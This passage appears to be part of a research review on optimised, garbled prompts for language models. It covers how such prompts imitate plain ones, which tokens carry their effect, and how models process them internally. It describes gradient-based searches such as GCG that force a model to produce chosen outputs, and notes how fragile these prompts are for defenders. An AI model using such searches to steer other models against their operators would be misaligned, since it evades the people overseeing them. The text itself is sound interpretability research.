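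The garbled star-formation prompt had a divergence of 4.4 from the original, against 16.3 for GPT-4's readable guess. If the logarithms are natural, a typical reply was about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These factors are large because they build up over a whole reply. Over 100 tokens, a divergence of 4.4 makes each token about 4% less probable on average, and 16.3 about 15%. The garbled prompt therefore closely imitates the original but is not strictly equivalent to it. The same is true of the other four examples that Melamed and colleagues print, which score between 1.6 and 4.3.

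### How much of the original comes back

The garbled prompts contain a lot of recognisable content. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the prompt includes the topic, the number and the word "ways". GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" from the same replies, which has neither the number nor "ways". The garbled prompt with the lowest divergence of the five examples, 1.6, contains the phrase "data model for a driver on a" unchanged from a request about car-sharing.

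Some of that wording may come from the starting point. Melamed and colleagues ran the search both from arbitrary tokens and from GPT-4's guess. The search beat the guess on 54% of 100 prompts when it started from arbitrary tokens, and on 92% when it started from the guess. The best results are therefore often plain questions that the search has corrupted in useful ways, so it isn't surprising that they contain English words.

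The transfer results also used prompts that began as GPT-4's guesses. Gemini Pro earned the top grade on 75 of 100 prompts, more than the 71 for Vicuna-7B, the model on which the search ran. Of the 14 models tested, only Claude 3 Haiku earned the top grade on fewer than half of the prompts. Most of what carries the effect is therefore not specific to Vicuna.

Answering the original request is an easier test than reproducing the full distribution of replies, though. A bare list such as "aerate soil, two ways" might well have passed it. Melamed and colleagues report no such test, so it is hard to say whether the strange tokens around the recognisable words contribute anything on other models.

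A further test used Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. These searches started from arbitrary tokens. Prompts found on the larger models worked very well on the smaller ones, while prompts found on the smaller models lost more of their effect on the larger ones. This may be because small models respond to some patterns that large ones have learned to ignore, but the experiment doesn't test that.

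### Garbled passages that models can translate back

Duan and colleagues looked for content more directly. Their search for a garbled string that models could turn back into a plain passage $S$ had this objective:

$$S'=\arg\max_{x}\sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

The sums run over models $M$ and reconstruction tasks $t$, such as a request to translate the string into natural language. The search began by shuffling the words of the passage and inserting exclamation marks. In each round, it used the gradients of two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, to find candidate single-token swaps, and kept the swap that made the original passage most probable across both models. When Duan and colleagues asked for a translation, the output matched the original word for word in 56% of the passages in one test set and 66% in the other.

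The more informative tests use different models, and tasks other than the translation that the search selected for. The first test set has 100 short statements that GPT-3.5 wrote about invented companies and people, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative". The model reads a garbled version of each statement and then a question in plain English. Because the entities don't exist, it can't answer from memory.

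However, the model can sometimes answer by picking out a word. If the question is which company launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, the model only has to find something in the garbled string that looks like a company name. Duan and colleagues therefore added 100 easy word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The answers to these don't appear in the text, so the model has to work them out.

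The baseline was the strings the search started from, which had the original words in random order with exclamation marks among them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The search used only the first two models.

| Model | Entities: plain | Entities: shuffled | Entities: garbled | Arithmetic: plain | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: garbled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
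| Mistral-7B | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

On the five models not used in the search, accuracy on the invented entities averaged 80% for garbled text, 98% for plain text and 54% for shuffled text. On arithmetic, the averages were 54%, 88% and 27%. NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a summary from the researchers' university, gives the arithmetic accuracy as about 61.6%, but that figure is garbled-text accuracy as a share of plain-text accuracy.

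Individual figures in the table are less reliable than the averages. Duan and colleagues also ran the test as a two-step conversation, in which the model received the context, acknowledged it, and then received the question. Llama-3-8B's arithmetic score rose from 58% to 77% on plain text and fell from 50% to 40% on garbled text, so how well it appeared to read garbled problems depended heavily on the format. The averages for garbled text changed much less, to 86% on entities and 51% on arithmetic.

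The ability doesn't come from training models to be helpful chatbots. Duan and colleagues gave base models, which haven't had that training, the arithmetic problems along with eight worked examples in plain English. Mistral-7B solved 38% of the garbled problems and 71% of the plain ones, and Llama-3-8B solved 42% and 87%.

### Learning from garbled instructions

If garbled text carries content, a model might also be able to learn from it. Duan and colleagues tested this with LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully written instructions with good answers, which developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, because the originals were too long for the search, and then replaced each one with a garbled version. They left the answers in plain English and fine-tuned models on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of each model on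 the same answers paired with the plain shortened instructions, with random tokens of the same length, or with no instructions.

Duan and colleagues then compared the models trained on garbled and on plain instructions using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges which of two replies is better. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The models trained on garbled instructions won 49.78% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. The abstract correctly gives the average as 49.71%, but the body of the paper gives 48.82%. Both are close to 50%, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

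A second benchmark, MixEval, uses questions with known answers and shows more clearly what the instructions contributed. The table shows overall scores out of 100.

| Instructions used in fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Garbled | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| None | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |

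For the two smaller models, training on the answers alone came within about four points of training on the full pairs. Near-parity on those models is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything from the garbled instructions. Llama-3-70B provides stronger evidence because it scored nearly 12 points higher with garbled instructions than with none, so it must have learned something useful from the garbled text about how the answers related to the requests.

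Duan and colleagues compared training on the garbled text with training on random tokens and empty instructions. Neither baseline contains any of the original words, so the garbled text's better results only show that it retains some information. The model may simply have learned from familiar words in a scrambled order. Training on the original instructions with their words shuffled would settle this, but Duan and colleagues did not include that comparison.

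In a related experiment, models fine-tuned on garbled arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% for models fine-tuned on the plain versions. The search evidently garbles text in a partly regular way that models can learn to handle, though they may have learned only which kinds of token to ignore. Duan and colleagues also acknowledge that the parity they found with LIMA doesn't extend to every task, and give fine-tuning on garbled arithmetic as an exception.

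### Features, or familiar words in noise?

The claim in the title, that unnatural languages are "not bugs but features", echoes a 2019 argument by Ilyas and colleagues about image patterns that classifiers can use but people don't notice. The claim combines two ideas that need separate evidence. The results on models outside the search support the first idea well, that the effect isn't a fault in a particular model. The second idea, that the garbled strings contain hidden patterns which carry meaning for models and not for people, is much more doubtful because the search begins with the original words and many of them remain at the end.

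One of the arithmetic problems reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms". The garbled version in the paper's appendix contains every distinct word and number of the original, among many scraps of computer code and stray words such as "algebra dinner!". A person who knew it was a scrambled arithmetic problem could probably pick out the original words and numbers, but couldn't be sure which number belonged to which animal.

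Duan and colleagues also ran the search without this head start, beginning from other tokens and barring the original words. They describe the results as significantly worse, but give no numbers. This is probably the most important experiment for the claim about hidden patterns, because a string that conveyed the starfish problem without any of its words would be real evidence of a code that models share and people can't read. The reported results suggest that their method can't reliably find such strings, though a better search might.

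Language models can also perform tasks on scrambled sentences, according to earlier findings reviewed in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), which compares this with people's ability to read words whose letters are out of order. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) deleted parts of prompts made of randomly chosen worked examples. The shortened prompts were ungrammatical, but they worked as well as prompts from earlier optimisation methods across various tasks and models. Deletion can't add a hidden code, so at least some strange but effective prompts consist entirely of parts of ordinary ones.

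Duan and colleagues mainly reply that their garbled strings beat the shuffled baseline by about 26 points on both tests. The baseline also has all the original words, so their presence can't be the whole explanation, which is a good argument against the simplest version of the keyword account. Shuffled words alone gave roughly two-thirds of the accuracy of garbled text on the entity questions, and half on arithmetic.

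The source of the other third or half is less clear. The search could have improved on its starting point by moving related words back together, or by replacing disruptive symbols with less disruptive ones. The garbled version of "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" opens with "The", "stock" and "price" in their original order. The baseline was also an arbitrary shuffle, while the search kept whatever its two models decoded best. A fairer baseline would shuffle each passage many times and keep the version the same two models decoded best. If that closed most of the gap, arrangement would explain the result without any hidden patterns.

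Duan and colleagues report another baseline in an appendix, but it proves little because it removed information that the garbled strings retained. They kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most affected a model's prediction, in their original order, and sometimes added random tokens. Llama-3-70B solved at most 28% of the arithmetic problems in this form, compared with 75% of the garbled ones. In their printed example, however, even the version that keeps 70% of the tokens has lost the number 14, which is needed to count the arms on Carly's collection.

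### What happens to the keywords

Duan and colleagues themselves explain the effect mostly in terms of keywords. They argue that models filter out the noise, keep the relevant words and work out how those words fit together. To test the filtering, they removed tokens one at a time and measured how far the model's final internal state moved:

$$I(x_i)=\big\|\,h(x_{1:n})-h(x_{1:n}\setminus x_i)\,\big\|_2$$

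Here $h$ is the last layer's representation at the final position, from which the model predicts its next token. On Llama-3-8B, removing a token that came from the original problem usually moved this representation more than removing one of the added tokens. That supports the keyword account and says little in favour of hidden patterns in the noise. (Token-by-token editing of other optimised prompts gives a less tidy picture.)

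The evidence that models put the keywords back in order is weaker. Duan and colleagues gave a model garbled and plain versions of a passage, each followed by the same plain question, and compared its internal representations. These became more alike as the model processed the question, especially at words related to the passage. They infer that the question helps the model organise the keywords. But these models process text from left to right, so a later question can't change the representations of the passage itself. The change must occur at the question's tokens, which are identical in both versions, so some convergence would be expected whatever came before. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated passage would show how much, but they report no such control.

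They also converted the internal representations of two passages into words, after stripping out the noise. For a scrambled sentence about Brandon selling geckos, the result included fragments in a sensible order, such as "He sold", along with a lot of repetition. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from another model's internal activations, to recover the grammatical structure of ordinary English sentences. For the garbled EcoGardens statement, the probe produced a tree with a branch roughly meaning that EcoGardens launched an initiative. However, a probe of this kind will produce a tree for any input, and they selected the sensible branch by hand. NUS Computing presents this analysis as showing understanding "far beyond keyword spotting", but one example is not enough to support that claim.

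The example NUS Computing uses to explain the process suggests that the question supplies some of the content the garbled string seems to carry. The words "twice", "Brandon", "sold" and "geckos" are scattered through the string, and the question is how many geckos Brandon sold the year before. The question already says who sold what and when, so the model only needs the missing quantities. Duan and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that models don't always understand the garbled text independently of its context.

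### Looking for a readable prompt with the same effect

If an optimised prompt works through ordinary content, it should be possible to write a readable prompt that has the same effect. Melamed and colleagues tried two ways of pushing their search towards readable English. The first was a fluency penalty. The search without it came closer to the original prompt's behaviour on 70% of prompts, but the penalised prompts still beat GPT-4's guesses on 81%. The second restricted the search to tokens found in English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 available and made no significant difference. The garbled prompts therefore don't need their foreign fragments, although removing them leaves gibberish made of English fragments.

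Nando Tezoh and colleagues got much better fluency from the random edits in BayesPrompt (August 2026). The method samples prompts $q$ in proportion to $\pi(q)=P(a\mid q)\,P(q)$, where $a$ is the desired answer. Each edit replaces, inserts or deletes tokens to give a new prompt $q'$, with a language model suggesting any new token, and BayesPrompt accepts the edit with probability

$$\alpha=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(q')\,Q(q\mid q')}{\pi(q)\,Q(q'\mid q)}\right)$$

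where $Q(q'\mid q)$ is the chance of proposing $q'$ from $q$. Apart from the correction for proposals, the rule accepts every improvement and occasionally accepts a change for the worse, which helps the search to leave dead ends.

BayesPrompt's prompts had slightly lower answer probabilities, which suggests that making prompts readable makes them less effective. But the real trivia questions were both readable and more effective than BayesPrompt's prompts, so some of the shortfall comes from the search rather than from a conflict between readability and effectiveness.

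A language model judge picked BayesPrompt's question as the one that would most naturally elicit the answer for 329 of the 371 trivia answers. The judge was told to consider naturalness and foreign characters, so this result partly measures fluency again. The rival methods also started from random tokens in this comparison. When GCG with a fluency term started from a fluent draft like BayesPrompt's, it came broadly close to BayesPrompt in fluency and answer probability. BayesPrompt accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits once it had settled down. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that it started in a good region, but it could also mean that the prompts stay close to their drafts.

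The printed examples are less impressive than the averages. For the answer "Roger Federer", BayesPrompt found a clumsy but relevant question about an award for the world's best men's tennis player. For the year Michigan last beat Ohio State in Columbus, it found "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?" That question has nothing in common with the original except that both ask for a date. In the 13 examples where the rival methods start from random tokens, the paper lists the target answer beside only two of BayesPrompt's questions and two of plain GCG's prompts. Evidently, a prompt can make an answer more probable without making the model give that answer.

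Other approaches get readability by training a model to write the prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training one model to write prompts that induce a given output in another, and rewarding it according to how probable the output becomes. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to generate text in reverse order, so that it can start from a reply and work back to a prompt. It counts any prompt that could have produced the reply as a solution. Since a reply doesn't identify a unique prompt, a recovered prompt may be readable and effective but differ from what the user wrote.

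Whether readable prompts are less effective also depends on the goal. *GFlowPO* (2026) optimises instructions for tasks such as judging how similar two sentences are. Its readable prompts substantially outperformed short hand-written ones, apparently because they spelled out rules that the originals left implicit. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. With plain GCG and no reward for fluency, prompts that activated the feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. This may be because a feature that responds to a topic responds most to words about that topic.

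None of these experiments translates a nonsense prompt into a plain one. Melamed and colleagues' method could test directly whether this is possible, if run in reverse. A researcher would take a nonsense prompt that had been optimised only to produce a particular output, sample 100 continuations of it, and search for a fluent prompt that made those continuations equally probable. A divergence near zero would mean that the nonsense had a plain equivalent, at least for that model. If good searches kept failing, it would be more plausible that some of these prompts work in a way that no readable request can imitate.

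## Editing experiments: which tokens matter and whether changes have predictable effects

Deleting or replacing tokens one at a time can show which parts of a nonsense prompt affect the output, which comparisons between whole prompts can't do. If the effects of these edits were predictable, someone might also be able to steer the output by editing the prompt.

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They first posted it in December 2024, with Pythia-1.4B as the main model, and published a revised version at a workshop in November 2025, with the larger Pythia-6.9B as the main model. Neither model has chat training, so both just continue the text they receive.

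The experimenters had the model continue passages from Wikipedia to the end of the sentence, and threw out continuations that closely matched the real article, since the model might have memorised those. For each remaining continuation, they used a version of GCG to search for a ten-token prompt that would make the model produce exactly the same text. They found 208 working prompts for Pythia-6.9B. The targets were short and came from the model itself, so they were probably easier to force than the sentences in Cherepanova and Zou's tests.

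### Four roles for a token

To prune a prompt, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried deleting each token in turn. If a deletion left the continuation unchanged, they kept the shorter prompt and started again, stopping when every deletion changed the continuation. They could drop at least one token from 73.2% of the prompts, and 2.6 tokens on average. We should expect some spare tokens, because the search always fills ten positions, even when fewer would be enough.

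They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. The substitutes that worked tended to be close in meaning when there were only a few, but were often unrelated to each other when there were many.

They use these results to distinguish four token roles: the last token, keywords, fillers and prunable tokens. One of their prompts, "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively", illustrates most of these roles. Pythia-6.9B continues it with ", as if they were a single bird."

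- The last token is "collectively", which leads naturally into a phrase about acting as one.
- "Feather" behaves like a keyword. Replacing it with "bands" turns the single bird into a single band.
- "Several" behaves like a filler. Replacing it with "Accordingly", an unrelated word, changes nothing.

This prompt still seems to have all ten tokens, but at least one other prompt contains tokens that can be pruned. That prompt, for Pythia-1.4B, starts with the name "Scott Brock", ends with "until Lisa put", and leads to "the finishing touches on the cover". The model produces the same words when the name is removed.

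A filler can be replaced with almost any other token but, unlike a prunable token, can't be deleted. This may be because deleting a token shifts the positions of its neighbours, but the experiment doesn't test that.

There is strong evidence that the last token plays a special role. In the tests on Pythia-1.4B, replacing it with almost any other token ruined the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models trained, but the last prompt token and the first output token typically formed a pair about as common as one from ordinary text. In 11.1% of the prompts, the last token matched the last token of the original Wikipedia passage. The search never used that passage, so it recovered the token from the continuation alone. The last token's importance makes sense because the model generates the first output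 token right after it, and the rest of the output builds on that first token.

The evidence that some tokens can be ignored regardless of context is much weaker. Rakotonirina and colleagues inserted three tokens at random positions in ordinary passages and measured how closely Pythia-1.4B's continuation matched the original, using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.40 for tokens that pruning had always removed and 0.37 for tokens it had always kept. The difference is tiny, though statistically significant with so many prompts. Whether a token matters seems to depend mostly on the prompt around it.

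The order of the keywords matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues kept the last token in place and shuffled the rest, the average score was only 0.06. They had expected order not to matter, and suggest that short runs of tokens, such as the fragments of a single word, have to stay together. When two neighbouring tokens in a prompt also occurred side by side in the Pile, the prompt had them in the more common order 60.5% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A tendency to follow the more common order can therefore explain only a small part of the effect of shuffling.

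### The same edits on ordinary text

Rakotonirina and colleagues also pruned the original Wikipedia passages to test whether these roles were peculiar to nonsense prompts or whether ordinary text responded to the same edits in the same way. They repeated the experiment on five other models, including three from the open OLMo family.

| Model | Optimised prompts tested | Optimised prompts with a prunable token | Plain passages with a prunable token |
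| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 99% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | over 99% |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 100% |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 100% |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 100% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 92% |

On Pythia-6.9B, an average plain passage could lose 61% of its tokens without changing the continuation. What was left often looked like a telegram or a list of unconnected words. The comparison with ten-token optimised prompts isn't entirely fair, because the passages averaged 39 tokens and had much more room for redundancy, but 95% of them also had a prunable token among their last ten. Shuffling the pruned passages was as destructive as shuffling the optimised prompts, with a score of 0.02, so extreme sensitivity to word order is not specific to gibberish.

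Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that strange prompts emerge from how models handle text in general. The pruning results support this fairly well. If a model's continuation of an ordinary sentence depends on a few tokens and a suitable ending, a search that doesn't reward grammar will supply those and fill the other positions with whatever works.

It may be hard to tell from the text alone which tokens a model needs. In plain passages, Rakotonirina and colleagues most often removed punctuation and common function words such as articles. But *DiffuMask* (2026), a method for shortening ordinary task prompts, removed parts of speech roughly in proportion to how often they occurred, at least in a small sample. The model's internals may be a better guide. When *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) greedily pruned models' reasoning text, the models' attention predicted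 the order of removal well. If this also worked for optimised prompts, analysts wouldn't have to try every deletion.

OLMo-7B-Instruct, in the last row of the table, is the exception. It is the only one of the six models with chat training, and its optimised prompts had far fewer unnecessary tokens than those for OLMo-7B. The difference is too large to be due to sampling chance, but we can't conclude from one pair of models that chat training generally has this effect.

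### Can people pick out the important tokens?

Rakotonirina and colleagues tested whether people can spot the important tokens, using themselves as the four judges. Each time, a judge saw a prompt and its output with one token marked, and decided whether that token was important. For example, one prompt ended "Railroad serves" and led to "the city of Terre Haute, Indiana", and the judge decided that "Railroad" was important.

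Tokens judged important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes out of 10,000. For the other tokens, the paper's main text gives a median of 15, but an appendix table gives 35. The median for all tokens together is also 15, so the main text probably uses that figure by mistake, and the true contrast is larger.

A crude rule that words matter and symbols don't would explain only some of this success. Among word-like tokens alone, those judged important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 23 for the others. The judges also made clear mistakes. The tokens they called important averaged 163 substitutes despite the median of 2, so some must have been easy to replace.

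The judges had the output as a hint, and they had also designed the experiment and knew what kinds of token to expect. A reviewer assessing a suspicious prompt before the model ran it would have neither advantage.

### How much each token contributes

Pruning only shows whether the output stays the same. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured how much each token contributes. They generated optimised prompts by the method behind the star-formation example, which imitates a plain prompt's whole distribution of replies, and then removed one token at a time. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the full prompt and $\mathbf{p}_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$, the influence score of that token is

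$$s_i=d_{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{p}_{-i})$$

This is the same divergence used to measure how far a garbled prompt is from a plain one. A score of zero means removing the token makes no difference to the replies.

The researchers tested 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they had trained on simple children's stories. The story model reads whole words, so its optimised prompts contain no word fragments. The table lists the three highest-scoring tokens in three pairs of prompts. The first two pairs are from the story model and the last is from Pythia-1.4B.

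| Plain prompt | Top tokens in the plain prompt | Top tokens in its optimised twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." | full stop (17.82), Bob (1.07), picture (0.94) | exclamation mark (14.04), Timothy (2.55), Pete (0.70) |
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop (14.80), Tom (7.65), played (2.13) | full stop (16.23), Bee (2.75), dancers (0.74) |
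| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop (4.00), Construct (2.04), book (1.74) | "?)." (3.68), URL (2.65), ":**" (0.77) |

In both kinds of prompt, one token usually had far more influence than the rest. If the logarithms are natural, removing the exclamation mark from Bob's twin made a typical reply more than a million times less probable. Removing "Timothy" made it about 13 times less probable, and removing "Pete" only halved its probability.

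Nouns were the most common type of token at every level of influence, except at the top rank in models without chat training, where punctuation was most common.

These scores probably exaggerate how much punctuation contributes to the content of the replies. After "played together in the grass.", the story model starts a new sentence. Without the full stop, it would first have to finish the old one, so any reply that begins with a new sentence becomes very improbable, whatever its content. The full stop's very large score may therefore reflect where the reply starts more than what it is about. This would also fit the result for chat models, if formatting separated the user's prompt from the reply.

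A token's influence can also be hard to guess by eye. The garbled twin of the Tom prompt contains the word "Tom", which a reader comparing the two prompts would pick out as the keyword. But removing it has less effect than removing any of the twin's three most influential tokens, which include "dancers". Perhaps other names in the twin, such as "Dickie", have the same effect as "Tom". Removing tokens one at a time can't detect this redundancy, because each of two redundant tokens looks unimportant while the other is still there.

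### Why random edits usually break the prompts

Cherepanova and Zou's results on editing are much less encouraging. They made random changes to prompts that had forced a model to produce a target sentence, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the prompts. Changing two or more tokens broke over 90%, and moving at least four tokens broke over 95%. In their introduction, they report that removing a single token lowers the success rate to below 20%, which means more than 80% of the prompts failed. The two figures could both be right, but "more than 70%" is safer to quote.

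This is compatible with the finding that most prompts contain tokens that can be removed and that most of the remaining tokens have harmless substitutes, because a random edit is still likely to do harm. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried every deletion and kept those that worked. If an average of 2.6 tokens in ten are removable, a random deletion hits a token the prompt needs about 74% of the time, or 81% if the average leaves out prompts that lost nothing. This is a rough estimate, because deleting one token can change whether another is removable, but it is close to what Cherepanova and Zou found.

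The difference between chosen and random edits is even greater for replacements. The median token has 15 harmless substitutes out of 10,000, so replacing it at random has a 0.15% chance of leaving the output unchanged. The averages are higher, at a few hundred substitutes, but the chance is still only a few per cent. Most tokens in these prompts therefore have a harmless substitute, even though nearly every possible replacement changes the output.

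On these numbers, the prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues tested were more sensitive to random replacement than those of Cherepanova and Zou. Prompt length may be one reason, since one token is a tenth of a prompt in the first study and a twentieth in the second. Pruning had also removed the most expendable tokens before the replacement test. The studies differed in other ways too, including the models, the target sentences and how long the searches ran, so the exact percentages aren't comparable.

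The success criterion also matters, because a token with modest influence on the overall distribution of replies can still be essential for producing an exact sentence. An influence score is small when a token changes the probabilities only slightly. Cherepanova and Zou, however, counted a prompt as working only if the reply contained the target word for word, so one wrong token meant failure. Their optimised prompts often left little margin for error. On Llama-2-7B, the average log perplexity of a Wikipedia target was 0.60, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55% for each token. A slight shift could easily let another token overtake the right one somewhere in the sentence.

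The type of replacement also affects the result. In their 2023 work on garbled twins, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with one fixed marker for an unknown word and found that this strongly disrupted the prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of replacements and attribute their more nuanced results to this. Using a single placeholder can show that a position matters, but not which other words would have worked there.

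Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the prompts. Cherepanova and Zou ran this test because punctuation was so common in the prompts for the Llama 2 models. One of those prompts contains "edit{{" and several other runs of brackets and symbols. Removing punctuation often deletes many tokens at once, and deleting just two random tokens already broke over 90% of prompts. Cherepanova and Zou don't report deleting the same number of other tokens for comparison, which they would need to do to show that punctuation is special. The 97% figure is therefore compatible with the high influence of final punctuation marks, but is weak evidence for it.

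This fragility could help defenders even if nobody understands the prompts, because a defender can alter an incoming prompt without knowing which tokens matter.

### Do edits have predictable effects?

Rakotonirina and colleagues noticed that some token replacements changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "mushrooms" with "face" turned "to describe the color of the mushroom" into "to describe the color of the face". On Pythia-1.4B, replacing "Dad" with "meal" turned "the need to protect his family" into "the need to protect his food". Changing Phoenix to Toronto likewise changed the output from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. These examples suggest that the model combines the meanings of at least some tokens, even when the prompt lacks normal grammar.

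The examples came from looking through the results by hand, so they don't show how common such changes are. To measure this, Rakotonirina and colleagues took the replacements that changed exactly one word of the output, about 3% of the total. They used FastText, a tool that represents words as numbers based on how people use them, to check whether the old or new output word was closer in meaning to each prompt token.

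If edits worked as a reader would expect, the original token would usually be closer to the old output word and the replacement closer to the new one. On Pythia-6.9B, the replacement was closer to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, and the original token was in 48%. On Pythia-1.4B, the figures in the first version of the study were 55% and 37%. The difference is in the expected direction on both models, so the printed examples aren't just luck.

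However, 59% is a poor basis for control. About three in 100 random replacements change a single word of the output, and the new word is closer in meaning to the replacement in fewer than two of those three, compared with 1.5 by chance. With 208 prompts and 10,000 replacements per token, 3% is still hundreds of thousands of cases. That is enough to establish a tendency and find impressive examples, but it doesn't help much in predicting the effect of a particular edit.

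The 3% figure leaves out some sensible changes that affect more than one word. In one prompt, replacing "Sarah" with "bias" changed "skills to protect herself and others" into "skills to protect the user from harm". It makes sense that "herself" disappears along with Sarah, but the two outputs share few word sequences, so Rakotonirina and colleagues classed the effect as strong, the same category as a complete change of subject. A measure based on meaning would probably find more orderly changes than BLEU does.

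Even so, nobody in these studies had to predict an edit's effect before running the model. In a proper test of control, people would see a prompt, its output and a planned replacement, then predict the new output. In a harder version, they would be given a desired change in the output and have to find an edit that produced it. The similarity test is much easier than either, because it only involves checking which of two words is closer to the output once the output is known.

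One of the printed prompts suggests that people would often guess the effect of an edit wrong. It reads "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and the model continues "to sell it to pay off her debts". A reader would naturally link "creditors" to the debts and "Anne" to "her". But when "Anne" was changed to "Im", the continuation became "to sell it to a wealthy collector", with no mention of debts even though "creditors" was still in the prompt. When a pair of brackets replaced "creditors" instead, the continuation became "to take a break from her work and go for a walk", which mentions neither the sale nor the debts. Both outputs make some sense in hindsight, but anyone who wanted to keep the sale and remove only the debts would probably have edited the wrong word. They would have to try many edits and keep the one that worked, which is much the same as running the original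 search again.

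## Measurements inside the model: how optimised prompts are processed

Editing experiments show which tokens change the output, but not what the model does with those tokens. With an open model, researchers can study this by recording every intermediate number the model computes as it runs.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and updates the list in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately, passing its activations through a few thousand units.

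Even if a probe trained on these activations can tell optimised prompts from natural ones, the model may not use the signal the probe detects. For example, a question typed in capital letters probably produces different activations from the same question in lower case, even if the model answers both in the same way. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as they expected.

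### Different units for different prompts

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared prompts that ask for the same facts in different ways. To ask for a place's continent, a person might write "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and the model supplies Y. AutoPrompt produced "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]", which worked better. A third kind of prompt consisted of five arbitrary vectors that don't correspond to any tokens.

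The models were OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, two small open models without chat training. OPT-1.3b got 28.8% of the facts right with the human prompts, 46.1% with AutoPrompt's and 58.0% with the vectors. The machine-generated prompts had an advantage because the searches used up to 1,000 examples of each kind of fact.

Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which feed-forward units each prompt activated. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the sets of units that prompts $A$ and $B$ activate, their overlap is

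$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|U_A\cap U_B|}{|U_A\cup U_B|}$$

Prompts of the same kind had average overlaps of 33% to 66%, compared with 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. Simple classifiers could also use the activations in any layer to tell the kinds apart, even for types of fact that weren't in their training data. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models had accidentally developed a "distinct pathway" for unnatural language.

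The low overlap is weak evidence for that, because many differences in style could produce it. Computer code and English prose would probably activate different units too. Kervadec and colleagues report no comparison with random tokens or shuffled human prompts. If random tokens activated the same units as AutoPrompt's prompts, those units would be responding to gibberish in general rather than to whatever makes AutoPrompt's prompts effective.

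Another of their results is harder to explain by style. Among human prompts for the same type of fact, pairs with more overlap agreed on more answers, and the correlation between overlap and agreement was 0.66 on one model and 0.60 on the other. Between human and AutoPrompt prompts, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.13. The model may process the two kinds of prompt differently even when it gives the same answer, or most of the units that differ between them may have little to do with the answer.

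Kervadec and colleagues ran the models on Wikipedia and noted which tokens activated each unit most strongly. On OPT-350m, units typical of human prompts responded to words like "noticed" and "really", while those typical of AutoPrompt's prompts responded to programming terms like "iterator" and "json". But only four units in each model met their criteria for being typical of AutoPrompt, and on OPT-1.3b those four responded to many more ordinary words. They say that looser criteria gave similar results. They chose units whose gradients suggested a large influence on the output, but didn't test this by switching any of them off.

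Whether a nonsense prompt works depends on what the model has learned. When AutoPrompt optimised prompts for copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, those copies got 0% of the facts right in nearly all cases.

### Rare tokens and accurate probes

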